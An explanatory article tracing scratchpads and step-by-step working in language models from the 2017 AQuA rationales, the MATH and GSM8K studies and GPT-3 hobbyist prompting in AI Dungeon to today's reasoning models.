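# Scratchpads and step-by-step intermediate computation as precursors of reasoning models

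## How a language model answers, and what writing steps changes

A scratchpad is a stretch of a language model's output in which the model records the intermediate states of a procedure before it gives a final answer. It is one form of intermediate computation, the work a model does between reading a question and answering it. Between 2017 and 2022, a few research groups found that neural language models could solve harder problems if they wrote this work out first, in symbols or in ordinary language. Since 2024, AI companies have trained models to do this at length, and these reasoning models have become a standard kind of AI system.

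When a language model writes out intermediate steps, much of the calculation can take place in those steps because of how the model produces text. Teachers also tell pupils to show their working, but this is partly to help the examiner.

### Tokens, passes and training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of one, sometimes a single digit. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. A small program picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so a reply of fifty tokens takes fifty runs.

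A single run of a language model is called a forward pass. The network takes in the text as numbers, processes them through a fixed stack of layers and outputs probabilities for the next token. Most leading models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let the calculation at one point in the text draw on results from earlier points. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion adjustable weights in 96 layers. Each token gets only those 96 layers of computation, whether it completes a greeting or a long division. A longer text requires more arithmetic per pass because attention has more positions to compare, but a hard question gets no more arithmetic per pass than an easy one of the same length.

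Training sets the model's weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the network predicts the next token throughout a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. GPT-3's pretraining covered 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Fine-tuning then trains the same model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for one task.

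Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights. The user places a few worked examples in the input, then a new question in the same form, and the model continues the pattern. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, enough for 10 to 100 examples in most tasks. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Brown and colleagues measured 64.3% accuracy with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The examples in such prompts usually paired a question with a bare answer, but they could also show the working between the two. Much of the later history concerns what happened when people added that working.

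### One problem, answered directly and in steps

A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils, gives 39 to its library and shares the rest equally among 7 classes. Working out how many pencils each class gets takes a multiplication (144 pencils bought), a subtraction (105 left) and a division (15 each).

Direct answering means giving the 15 with no written steps. Suppose that each digit is a separate token, as *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) ensured in its addition experiments by putting spaces between the digits. The first token of the answer is then a 1, and it already depends on all three operations. The network has to find the product, subtract 39 and divide the result, in that order, in one pass through its layers. Some of this can begin while the model reads the question, since attention carries partial results forward. But only the layers above layer 40 can use a result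 computed there, so a chain of dependent operations can't be longer than the number of layers.

A large network may still get three small operations right by estimating the answer, by having memorised it, or because it has enough layers to compute it. Nye and colleagues were unsure how much the theoretical limits matter in practice, because a large transformer may in effect have memorised the answers over a useful range of inputs. But the number of layers stays fixed as problems get longer. Nye and colleagues also noted that GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits from a few examples.

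Now let the model write its working first:

> 6 × 24 = 144. 144 − 39 = 105. 105 ÷ 7 = 15.

If each digit and sign counts as one token, that is 29 tokens and so 29 forward passes, compared with two for the answer alone. In a network of 96 layers, the number of layers applied one after another rises from 192 to 2,784. Once the model has written 144, that number becomes input to the bottom layer, so all 96 layers are available for the subtraction. A problem with ten operations takes a longer text and so more passes. Nye and colleagues called this adaptive computation time.

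They expected two other gains. Writing stores partial results, so later passes can look up the 144 in the text and the network doesn't have to hold every result in its internal activity. Writing also forces the model to settle on an exact number, whereas an unfinished result inside the network is a pattern of continuous values that may be slightly off and drift further with each operation.

Errors in the written steps persist too. If the model mistakenly writes 142, the next line may subtract correctly from that wrong number and arrive at 103. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad preserves intermediate results but doesn't check the steps between them. But a person can read the lines and see where the calculation went wrong, which Nye and colleagues found useful when they revised the format of their scratchpads.

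The same paper's experiments on addition and program execution provided evidence that written steps help in practice. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) summarises later theoretical work showing that chain of thought (intermediate steps in ordinary language) lets transformers of bounded depth solve problems they otherwise could not.

The model needs no new part for any of this. In the notation of *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the model receives a question Q, writes reasoning tokens R and then writes answer tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, which together make up the answer A. The probability of that answer is

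> p(A | Q, R) = π(a₁ | Q, R) × π(a₂ | Q, R, a₁) × …

where π is the model's ordinary next-token prediction, the same process that produced R. Direct answering is the case in which R is empty. The steps have their effect by being part of the text from which the model predicts its answer. Nothing in the formula requires them to be true, or the answer to follow from them.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write long intermediate steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The method suits mathematics and coding well because a program can check the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reasoning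 models use more test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question, so users wait longer and pay more.

Reasoning models are the norm by late 2026. In an analysis of September 2026 data, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, treats every model released after 27 February 2025 as a reasoning model, though it does so "for simplicity" and not from a count. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to hundreds of models, the share of tokens going through reasoning models rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than half by that November, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025).

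### Where the steps come from

Researchers have used "step by step" for at least four things that look similar in print but differ in who or what supplied the steps.

In the oldest version, people wrote the steps. A developer fine-tunes a model on rationales, which are written solutions or explanations that lead to an answer, until the model writes its own. Huang and Chang's 2022 survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cites two examples. Rajani and colleagues found in 2019 that a model trained on explanations did better on commonsense questions. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on full solutions to competition mathematics problems, but the models' accuracy was rather low. Rationales take a lot of time to collect, and a model trained on one set of them may learn the set's quirks instead of the reasoning.

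A computer program can write out the steps for a task it can already do. It can add random numbers by the schoolbook method and print every carry, or run a piece of code and print the value of each variable after each line. The scratchpad work of Nye and colleagues mainly used steps of this kind. Producing them takes little effort and introduces no mistakes, but it requires an algorithm for the task, and anyone who has that algorithm can get the answers without a language model. Such experiments are interesting for what they show about the network.

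Prompting models to write out steps became prominent in 2022. In chain-of-thought prompting, each few-shot example includes a worked solution. The standard example, which Huang and Chang reproduce, concerns a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution shows that the cans hold 6 balls and adds 5 and 6 before giving the answer, 11. Given a few such examples, the model writes out steps for the next question too. Kojima and colleagues used no examples and just added "Let's think step by step" after the question. Neither procedure changes the model's weights, so on Huang and Chang's account the prompt elicits reasoning without improving the model's capacity for it.

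Reasoning models learn most of their steps from their own attempts at problems. In this process, called reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem and training rewards those that end in the right answer, so the kinds of working that lead there become more frequent. The best-known examples are OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Beyond Imitation* reports that reinforcement learning often beats fine-tuning on annotated steps in mathematics, but that it also leads to "overthinking", working that goes on far longer than the problem needs.

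Prompting, training on written steps and training by reward overlap. Nye and colleagues put scratchpads into few-shot prompts as well as into training data. STaR, a method from 2022, had a model write its own rationales, kept the ones that reached a correct answer, fine-tuned the model on those and repeated the cycle, which is some way towards learning from reward. But the distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence. Gains from human rationales show that a model can profit from imitating explanations, and a correct program trace shows that it can carry out a procedure present in its training data. Neither result shows whether ordinary pretraining has already instilled some ability to work in steps, though the prompting results suggest that it has. It took training by reward to settle whether that ability can grow when nobody writes the steps.

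### From 2017 to 2025, and the view from 2021

In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues trained a network to write rationales for algebra problems, and in 2019 Rajani and colleagues published work on commonsense explanations. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, and players and hobbyists were soon getting it to explain its arithmetic. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues published a dataset of competition mathematics problems, then Cobbe and colleagues introduced a verifier (a model that judges whether a proposed solution is correct), and the scratchpad paper appeared late in the year. Chain-of-thought prompting, Kojima and colleagues' phrase "Let's think step by step" and STaR all date from 2022. Over the next two years researchers compared outcome rewards, which score only the final answer, with process rewards, which score each written step. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek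 released R1 on 20 January 2025. According to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025), all the AI labs developed reasoning models during 2025.

By the end of 2021, only the first half of this sequence had appeared: rationales with mixed results, anecdotes from GPT-3's users, and scratchpads that worked on sums and short programs. There were also other remedies to choose from. Graves in 2016, and Banino and colleagues in 2021, had designed networks that could vary how much computation they used on different parts of a task. The Neural Turing Machine of 2014 fed a network's state back into it to support longer calculations. Nye and colleagues left the network as it was and changed the text they trained it on. This was easier to try, but it didn't prove that the approach would lead to more. What could an informed reader have concluded in 2021, and was there enough evidence to distinguish written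 steps from equally promising ideas that came to nothing?

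## Written solutions to maths word problems, 2017–2021

Maths word problems provided some of the earliest evidence on whether writing out steps helps a neural network. Their answers are short and easy to mark, and exam websites and hired writers can provide worked solutions for training. Three groups trained networks on such solutions between 2017 and 2021, with mixed results. In 2017 a small network scored above chance on algebra questions. In early 2021 a much larger model did worse on competition problems when it wrote a solution before its answer. Later that year an even larger model, tested on easier problems, solved about four times as many with written steps as without.

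### Algebra problems and hidden instructions

In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) released AQuA, a dataset of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with rationales. They began with 34,202 questions like those in the GMAT and GRE, two graduate admission tests. Many websites publish such questions with explanations. Crowd workers then wrote another 70,318. Each worker saw five existing questions, picked one and wrote a similar question with a different answer and rationale. Some new questions changed little more than the numbers, so the group searched by hand for near-copies of the 500 problems set aside for development and testing, and removed them from the training data. Rationales average about 106 tokens, compared with 77 for questions.

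One of the problems is to find the probability that two cards drawn from a pack of 52 are both kings. The rationale divides the number of possible pairs of kings (6) by the number of possible pairs of cards (1,326) to get 1/221, which is option C. A network that only predicts the next word can learn the style of such a solution, but it also has to produce the right numbers. Ling and colleagues gave their network a way to calculate values such as 1,326.

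The network was recurrent, meaning it processed text one token at a time and carried a fixed-size state from each token to the next. At each step it predicted an instruction instead of a word, and an ordinary program executed that instruction. The 22 operations included addition, division, square roots and "Choose", which counts combinations. The network also predicted whether the result should go into the visible rationale or into a hidden memory for later instructions to use. For most words, the instruction simply printed the word. The non-trivial instructions for the card problem are as follows.

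| Instruction | Result | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the fifth word of the question into a number | 52 | memory (m₁) |
| Turn m₁ into text | "52" | rationale |
| Print "C" | "C" | rationale |
| Print "2" | "2" | rationale |
| Print "=" | "=" | rationale |
| Turn the "2" just printed into a number | 2 | memory (m₂) |
| Choose(m₁, m₂) | 1326 | memory (m₃) |
| Turn m₃ into text | "1326" | rationale |

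The rationale now reads "52C2 = 1326". The same operations give 6 for the kings and 1/221 for the quotient. The last operation, "Check", finds 1/221 among the five options and returns the letter C. The network chooses which operation to apply to which numbers but never does the arithmetic itself.

The training data contained the rationales but no instructions, so the training procedure had to find instructions that would reproduce each rationale. For every token, it tried the combinations of operations that could produce that token with at most one intermediate value. To explain the 1326 in the text, for instance, it could try operations on the numbers it already had until it reached Choose(52, 2). A search given only the question and the letter C would have to guess the whole chain of operations at once. Ling and colleagues wrote that their method failed on the task without the rationales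 because there were too many possible programs, but they reported no accuracy figure for this.

On the 250 test problems, the network chose the right option 36.4% of the time. Three ordinary recurrent networks scored between 20.2% and 20.8%, about what guessing among five options would give. The gap of about 39 problems is too large to be luck. All four networks wrote rationales before answering, but the three weaker ones had no machinery for calculating, so the gap does not measure the value of written steps. The simplest of the three tended to write only something like "Answer should be D". The other two could copy words and numbers from the question, which more than doubled the overlap between their rationales and the human ones on a standard measure of text similarity. Their accuracy still stayed at chance.

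Ling and colleagues remarked that even the successful network generally solved only problems that took one or two operations. In their example, the question was how many cakes make 120 slices at 10 slices a cake, and the network wrote that 120 / 10 = 12. Longer rationales like the one about the kings were, in their words, "still an unsolved problem". The study showed that a network could learn from human explanations to set up simple sums, provided that a program did the arithmetic.

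### Arithmetic with no written steps

*Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) showed more clearly where networks struggle when they have no room for intermediate results. The researchers trained networks to give only the final answer to program-generated school-level questions, with two million training examples of each type. A transformer with 30 million weights got at least 90% right on adding and subtracting several numbers, and on multiplying and dividing several numbers, but about 50% on expressions that mixed all four operations with brackets.

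The answers in all these sets were of similar size, so bigger numbers don't explain the drop. Saxton and colleagues suggested that a network can add a row of numbers more or less in parallel, but must work out the values 8 and 7 before it can multiply in an expression such as (3 + 5) × (9 − 2). They found the same weakness in other tasks with intermediate values, such as evaluating polynomials, and concluded that the networks had learned "relatively shallow tricks" rather than a general procedure. Their conclusion is supported by the networks' failure to add seven ones, for which they answered 6, even though they could add up to six ones correctly.

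Saxton and colleagues also gave a recurrent network extra steps of computation between the question and the answer, with blank input and no output. Performance improved as the number of these steps rose from 0 to 16. So some of the benefit of a pause before answering can come from computation alone, at least in a recurrent network. Their networks could not write down intermediate steps, so the results identify a problem that written steps might solve but do not show whether they solve it.

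### Competition problems: worse with steps

The first direct test had discouraging results. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each has a full solution that ends in a boxed answer, so a program can find and mark the answer in a model's output. The problems are also hard for people. In an informal trial on 20 of them, with an hour to work and all calculation done by hand, a student who disliked mathematics got 8 right and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

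Most of the experiments used GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, in sizes up to 1.5 billion weights. Hendrycks and colleagues first trained the models on 23 gigabytes of extra mathematics exercises, many with worked solutions, and then fine-tuned them on MATH. Half the fine-tuning examples followed the problem with the label "Final Answer:" and the bare answer, and the other half used the label "Full Solution:" and the whole worked solution. A single trained model could therefore answer either way, depending on the label. This design is good for isolating the effect of writing steps because the weights are the same in both conditions.

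The largest GPT-2 model got 6.9% of the test problems right (about 345) when it answered directly and 5.3% (about 265) when it wrote a solution first. If one treats the two scores as independent samples, the gap is a little over three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both conditions used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and extends the most probable ones, but the search kept 20 candidates for bare answers and only 10 for full solutions. The published figures don't show whether this difference affected the scores.

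Hendrycks and colleagues had reasons to hope that writing out a solution would help. They called the written solution "scratch space" and argued for it in much the same way as Nye and colleagues did for scratchpads. They attributed the drop to a "snowballing effect", in which an early mistake misleads the model in everything it writes afterwards, and expected the effect to fade once models wrote more reliably.

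The printed solutions show how unreliable the model's writing was. For a problem about the chance of walking around a square in four random steps, the model simply gave a probability of 5/10, or 1/2, where the right answer is 1/128. For another, asking for the smallest value of a fraction, it wrote a string of false inequalities and then boxed 8, which is correct, so the steps can't have justified the answer. The output usually stayed on topic and the mathematical typesetting was correct, much as the weaker networks of 2017 had learned to imitate the form of a rationale.

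In a further experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues gave a GPT-2 model with 0.7 billion weights part of the human solution and asked for the final answer, so the model did not have to write those steps itself. It scored 6.4% with none of the solution and about 40% with everything except the final answer. This large gain fits the account that early mistakes snowball. But the model still failed on about 60% of problems when given all but the answer. Some of these partial solutions leave work to do after the last line, but many state the answer almost outright. A model this weak would have failed many problems even if it had made no early mistakes.

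Training on solutions seemed to help the model, even though writing them did not. A model fine-tuned only on answers scored 6.3%, while the model that had also seen solutions scored 6.9%. The 0.6-point gain is only about 1.2 standard errors by the same rough estimate, so it may be due to chance.

Hendrycks and colleagues did not test written steps on MATH with GPT-3, the largest model available at 175 billion weights. They prompted it with eight example problems that showed only the answers, since full solutions would have taken up too much of the input, and it scored 5.2%. The negative result therefore applies to a model with less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless forecast from their low scores that larger models alone would not solve MATH in the foreseeable future.

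### Grade-school problems: better with steps

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI thought MATH was so hard that it was difficult to measure progress on it. They also criticised AQuA because many of its problems follow the same templates and its rationales were poorly quality-controlled. They hired people to write GSM8K, a new set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems, 7,500 of them for training. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. Other workers then solved each problem, and the group repaired or discarded those on which the answers disagreed. In a final check on a smaller sample, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems.

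The writers explained their solutions in ordinary language and in their own style. In one example, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The solution first calculates that she bakes 8 dozen cookies, then converts this to 96 cookies, and then divides by 16 to get 6 for each person.

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 family, mainly those with 6 billion and 175 billion weights. The models often made arithmetic mistakes, so the group added calculator annotations in double angle brackets to the training solutions, as in `4*2 = <<4*2=8>>8`. At test time, whenever a model wrote an expression and an equals sign in this form, a calculator computed the value and replaced the model's own digits. The model still chose which calculation to do, as the 2017 network had.

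A 6-billion-parameter model that wrote a full solution before its answer got 20.6% of the test problems right. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of model to give only the final answer, it got 5.2%. The test set had about a thousand problems, so sampling error is only a point or so either way, and the 15-point gap is clearly real. Their paper covers this comparison in two sentences, in the middle of a discussion of training settings.

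But that gap reflects three changes. The model that wrote solutions could do more computation before it answered, and it could read its own earlier results. It had also been trained on 7,500 worked solutions, whereas the other had been trained only on their final numbers. And it had the calculator, which is of no use to a model that writes only an answer. Cobbe and colleagues gave no figure for written steps without the calculator, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the steps themselves. Training on solutions had only a weak effect in the MATH study, which suggests that imitation alone contributed little, though the problems there were so hard that any effect would have been difficult to see.

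### Choosing among a hundred attempts

Cobbe and colleagues observed, like Hendrycks and colleagues, that a written solution seldom recovers once it goes wrong. To address this, they had the model make many separate attempts at each problem and trained a verifier to judge them.

To build the verifier, they first fine-tuned a generator model on the training solutions, but for only two passes through the data, because longer training made its solutions too alike. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, choosing each token partly at random so that the solutions differed. A program marked each solution by its final answer alone. This produced around 750,000 marked solutions without further human effort, and they trained the verifier on these to predict the marks. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to the new problem, and the system returned the one the verifier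 scored highest.

One test problem concerns a kennel with 3 German Shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms a day each, and 2 bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms each. The fine-tuned model with 6 billion weights multiplied 5 by 7 days and 2 by 7 days and arrived at 49 kilograms a week. Its calculator did the arithmetic correctly, but the model had set up the wrong multiplications. When a verifier picked among 100 attempts, it selected a solution that multiplied by the number of dogs and reached the correct total of 147 kilograms.

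On the full test set, the 6-billion-weight model with a verifier did slightly better than the 175-billion-weight model without one. Cobbe and colleagues described this as equivalent to making the model about 30 times larger. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the best system scored 55% on a set of test problems, nearly twice the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3. A small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60% on the same problems.

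This gain takes more computation, since the system writes 100 solutions where the plain model writes one. For the smaller model, accuracy rose with the number of attempts up to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a large enough pool is likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and inferred that the verifier may often rely on rough signs of a good solution instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

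When solutions are marked only by their final answer, one that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning can still count as correct. The verifier was trained on such marks but sometimes detected faulty reasoning anyway. In one published example, it gave a low score to a solution with a right answer and a wrong explanation. It produced a score after every token, but it learned all of these scores from the final result. Researchers began to grade individual steps in the following years.

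### Why the results differed

The three studies changed several things at once.

| Study | Problems | Model that wrote the steps | Arithmetic | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Multiple-choice algebra | Two-layer recurrent network | Executed by a program | No figure | 36.4% (chance is 20%) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Competition mathematics | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | Done by the model | 6.9% | 5.3% |
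| Cobbe and colleagues | Grade-school word problems | GPT-3 family, 6 billion weights | Calculator | 5.2% | 20.6% |

Sampling is the easiest difference to set aside. The 30-fold gain from the verifier depended on 100 attempts at each problem, but written steps helped on GSM8K even without a verifier, scoring 20.6% against 5.2% with a single attempt per problem in each case.

The number of training examples does not explain the disagreement either. MATH and GSM8K each had 7,500 training problems with solutions, and Hendrycks and colleagues trained their models on far more mathematics beforehand. AQuA was more than ten times larger than either, but the network trained on it could solve only the simplest problems. The quality of the solutions may matter more. The people who wrote GSM8K's solutions were told to explain as much as possible, while solutions to competition problems often skip several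 lines of algebra that readers can supply for themselves. A model that imitates such solutions has to skip the same steps. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies trained the same model on both terse and detailed solutions to the same problems.

Difficulty probably explains much of the difference, because errors snowball over a long solution. Suppose that a written solution succeeds only if every step is right, and that each step has a 0.75 probability of being right. A four-step solution then succeeds with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%, a large gain over the 5.2% scored by direct answering. A ten-step solution succeeds with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, a small loss from the 6.9% scored by direct answering. The same reliability per step can thus produce both results. These numbers are only illustrative, since competition problems have no fixed number of steps and a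 wrong step is sometimes harmless. Still, the finding on MATH need not mean that written steps are a bad idea in general. They help when the chance of getting every step right exceeds the chance of answering correctly without them, and a modest improvement in each step has a large effect on a long solution. If the reliability per step rises from 0.75 to 0.9, the ten-step solution succeeds 35% of the time.

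A larger model makes fewer mistakes per step, and so does a model with a calculator. The 6-billion-weight model had both advantages over GPT-2, and its problems were easier. The published comparisons don't show which of these three differences turned the loss into a gain. Finding out would have required further runs, such as GPT-2 on GSM8K, or the larger model on MATH with and without a calculator. A program did the arithmetic in both studies with encouraging results, while the model did its own in the study with discouraging results, which suggests the calculator may have helped. However, many of the printed failures on MATH are mistakes about what to calculate, which a calculator would not have prevented.

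Each study isolates some factors within its own experiments. In the 2017 results, rationales without a means of calculation left accuracy at chance. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the weights fixed and showed that writing out steps could lower the accuracy of a model trained on good solutions. The work on GSM8K showed that a fixed model could solve many of the problems it had missed if it was allowed other attempts. At the end of 2021, the headline scores gave one result for written steps and one against. The details gave some reason to favour the positive result, because the negative one came from a model that could hardly complete a correct solution begun by someone else.

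### Small models and saturated tests

Later work weakens the idea that GPT-2 was simply too small. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reported that GPT-2 Large, which has about half as many weights as the biggest model in the MATH study, performed about as well on arithmetic problems with written steps as GPT-4 did without them.

The comparison favours the small model because GPT-4 had to answer immediately, but it shows that a network of this size can benefit from intermediate steps on suitable problems.

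Training data from a stronger model can also make up for small size. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion weights, slightly fewer than the largest GPT-2, trained on synthetic word problems. GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, wrote both the problems and their solutions, which were short Python programs. This training raised the small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 44.6% to 68.2%, and a verifier that chose among its attempts raised it to 81.5%. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that a model fine-tuned only on their own training set would need 10¹⁶ weights, several million times as many, to reach 80%.

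It is now clear that written steps help capable models with mathematics, although the MATH study had found that they lowered accuracy. In 2022 researchers found that prompts with worked examples could raise scores on GSM8K without fine-tuning. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared written steps with direct answering for 14 language models on 20 datasets, and found large gains mainly in mathematics and other symbolic tasks, with much smaller gains elsewhere.

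GSM8K and MATH have since stopped being useful for comparing the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to its apparent ceiling and the differences between them are too small to be reliable. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined were saturated. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a "saturated legacy benchmark". Vals AI no longer runs *MATH 500*, its test on 500 of the MATH problems, on new models. As of 9 January 2026, the highest score on that test was 96.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MATH-500 score, but cautions that developers may leave out a test for reasons other than saturation.

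High scores on old public tests call for some caution because, as Vals AI points out, the problems and solutions have been online for years and may have entered the models' training data. Comparing one model in two settings is less exposed to this objection. On the same list, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.8% in its ordinary mode and 91.6% when it could reason at length before replying. The model can write out a solution in both modes, so the difference reflects the longer working. The later Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93.0% and 95.4% in the same two modes, which leaves little room for longer working to show any benefit on these problems.

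## Players and hobbyists who had GPT-3 explain its sums, 2020–2021

In July 2020, about two months after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, players of a text adventure game reported that the model could solve maths problems when a character in the story explained the working. They had no training data and could not change the model's weights, so they could only change the prompt. Other hobbyists soon posted similar tricks, and a few worked out why the tricks might help.

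In the game AI Dungeon, players typed what their character did or said, and a language model wrote what happened next. Subscribers could choose a model called Dragon, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the game. Players who disliked a continuation could ask for another, which they called a re-roll. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so a re-roll could replace a wrong answer with a right one.

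### Characters who could do arithmetic

Most of the dated record comes from the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* (2026), a list of links on the website of the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Its earliest entries about GPT-3 are three sets of anonymous posts from 4chan, two of them from /vg/, the forum's board for video games. In one set, players talk to Holo, the "wise wolf" of a Japanese fantasy series. Another is a screenshot of arithmetic in a scenario with Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. The directory runs from newest to oldest, and these entries appear just below two tweets of 17 July 2020, so the posts should date from that day or earlier.

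The players gave a character a maths problem and asked her to explain it step by step, according to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of a later magazine article. She worked through it in her own voice and reached the solution. One 4chan user thought this made sense because, if a model comes from human language, you have to talk to it like a person.

When asked for an explanation, the model is more likely to write out its working than to give only a number, and it can then base its answer on that working. Having it speak as a clever character may also have helped by making correct working more likely. With only a few games, the players could not tell these two effects apart.

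The story could also get in the way of an explanation. Some players tried to have AI Dungeon's characters explain how to balance parentheses, so that every opening bracket has a closing one. One of them complained that even characters introduced as mathematicians acted stupidly, and that the game would write something like "Bob writes the answer on the blackboard. You see he is correct!" Another player, in a cyberpunk setting, found a mathematician and told him to write his explanation in a notebook. The game's text described the man's writing appearing on the page. When the player opened the notebook, the text described it as containing everything one could want to know about basic maths. This continuation works as fiction, but it contains no steps in which the calculation could take place.

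A user called kleptid posted the tweets of 17 July. One reported that teaching GPT-3 a brute-force "for loop" that checks answers "also seems to work". In such a loop, the model tries one candidate after another. To solve 3x + 4 = 19, for instance, it would write that x = 1 gives 7, x = 2 gives 10 and so on, until x = 5 gives 19. Each line needs only a small sum, and the list shows which candidates the model has already tried. Such discoveries probably had a small audience. Three of the tweets about GPT-3 that Gwern (2020) posted that July got between 13,000 and 14,000 views each.

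### Adding up a list with two copies of GPT-3

Zachary Robertson took a more systematic approach in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT-3 Directly*, a 2020 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He used AI Dungeon to add up a list of numbers by recursion, in which a procedure applies itself to smaller and smaller versions of the same problem. The sum of a list is its first item plus the sum of the rest. For the list 5, 8, 2, the procedure removes each number in turn, and a running total goes from 5 to 13 to 15.

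Robertson first asked the model how to do this. It did not explain the first step properly but recovered after more prompting. He then set up two games in separate browser tabs. The prompt in one gave examples of picking the first item from a list, which the model did very well. The other game kept the running total. The model made some mistakes there at first, then managed simple additions but struggled with large ones. Robertson remarked that it had almost learned to carry before it "over-fit", or stuck too closely to its examples. A full run took two re-rolls, both after the model failed to give an answer.

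Both tasks are small enough for a single forward pass, at least with small numbers. The harder part is knowing what to do next with each result, and Robertson did this himself, running the two games side by side. In chain of thought, one model writes all the steps into one text and also determines which step comes next. His experiment showed that GPT-3 could carry out the steps of a procedure if someone else directed them. He also hoped that other copies of GPT-3 could check the output, since criticism seemed to him much easier than generation. OpenAI used a similar idea the following year in its verifier for grade-school problems, but trained the verifier for that purpose.

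According to Lara Translate, Robertson presented the work in September 2020, but Gwern's directory lists his post directly after the tweets of 17 July. The September date may belong to a second piece by Robertson, *GPT-3: Imitation Learning That Imitates Learning*, which the directory lists a few entries later.

### One attempt, line by line

A reader of Robertson's post pasted its opening question into a new game and published the short result.

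The prompt has three sentences. The first, "Say I want to sum the items in a list", sets the task. The second asks how to do it recursively. The third states that the answer involves two steps, so a person has outlined the solution before the model starts writing.

The model's first sentence was "First, I need to know how many items there are in total." A count could tell a recursive procedure when to stop, but nothing that follows uses it. In the second sentence, the model wrote that it needed to find out which item is at the top of the list, which is correct because that is the item to take off. These sentences used up the two steps mentioned in the prompt, but neither included the instruction to add the top item to the sum of the others, without which there is no recursion.

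The model then wrote the label "A:" and answered, "You could use recursive_sum()", a function name that only repeats the question. The answer doesn't use the two steps, which come before the "A:", so the model had in effect continued the question with them. Another reader advised ending the prompt with "A:" so that the model would start on the answer.

Robertson replied that the reader had given up too early, after the first response, and could have answered the model with more information, as he had. This is fair advice for someone who wants a result, but it makes the claim hard to test. If a failure means that the user should have said more, the experiment partly measures the user's skill. Robertson admitted that finding the right prompts had not been trivial and that he had almost quit several times.

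The reader may not have been using GPT-3. He had switched on Dragon, but he had also started a "custom" game. A LessWrong commenter called oceaninthemiddleofanisland discovered that custom games ran on Griffin, AI Dungeon's lesser model, and that players had to start from a ready-made scenario and edit it to get Dragon. The commenter also suspected that the developer had changed Dragon itself without telling players, perhaps to save money. If custom games already ran on Griffin when the reader tried his, the failed reproduction is weak evidence about GPT-3.

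### Inner monologues, drafts and critics

Other people got intermediate text out of the model without a story. Later in 2020, a user called blixt recommended having GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses. This is closer to a modern chain of thought than Robertson's method because the model itself writes the extra text in the middle of its output.

The fullest set of tips came from oceaninthemiddleofanisland, who found that GPT-3 did better on Boolean logic and simple equations if it could break up the problem or make several attempts. To get a program that turns text into Pig Latin, a children's code that moves letters around within words, the commenter first had GPT-3 list five possible strategies and pick the most plausible. Once GPT-3 had written the program, the commenter told it that it had made several mistakes, let it list what they might be and asked it to try again,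 repeating this as often as the length of the prompt allowed. The final program did not always work, but it was "a lot better" than one written in a single attempt.

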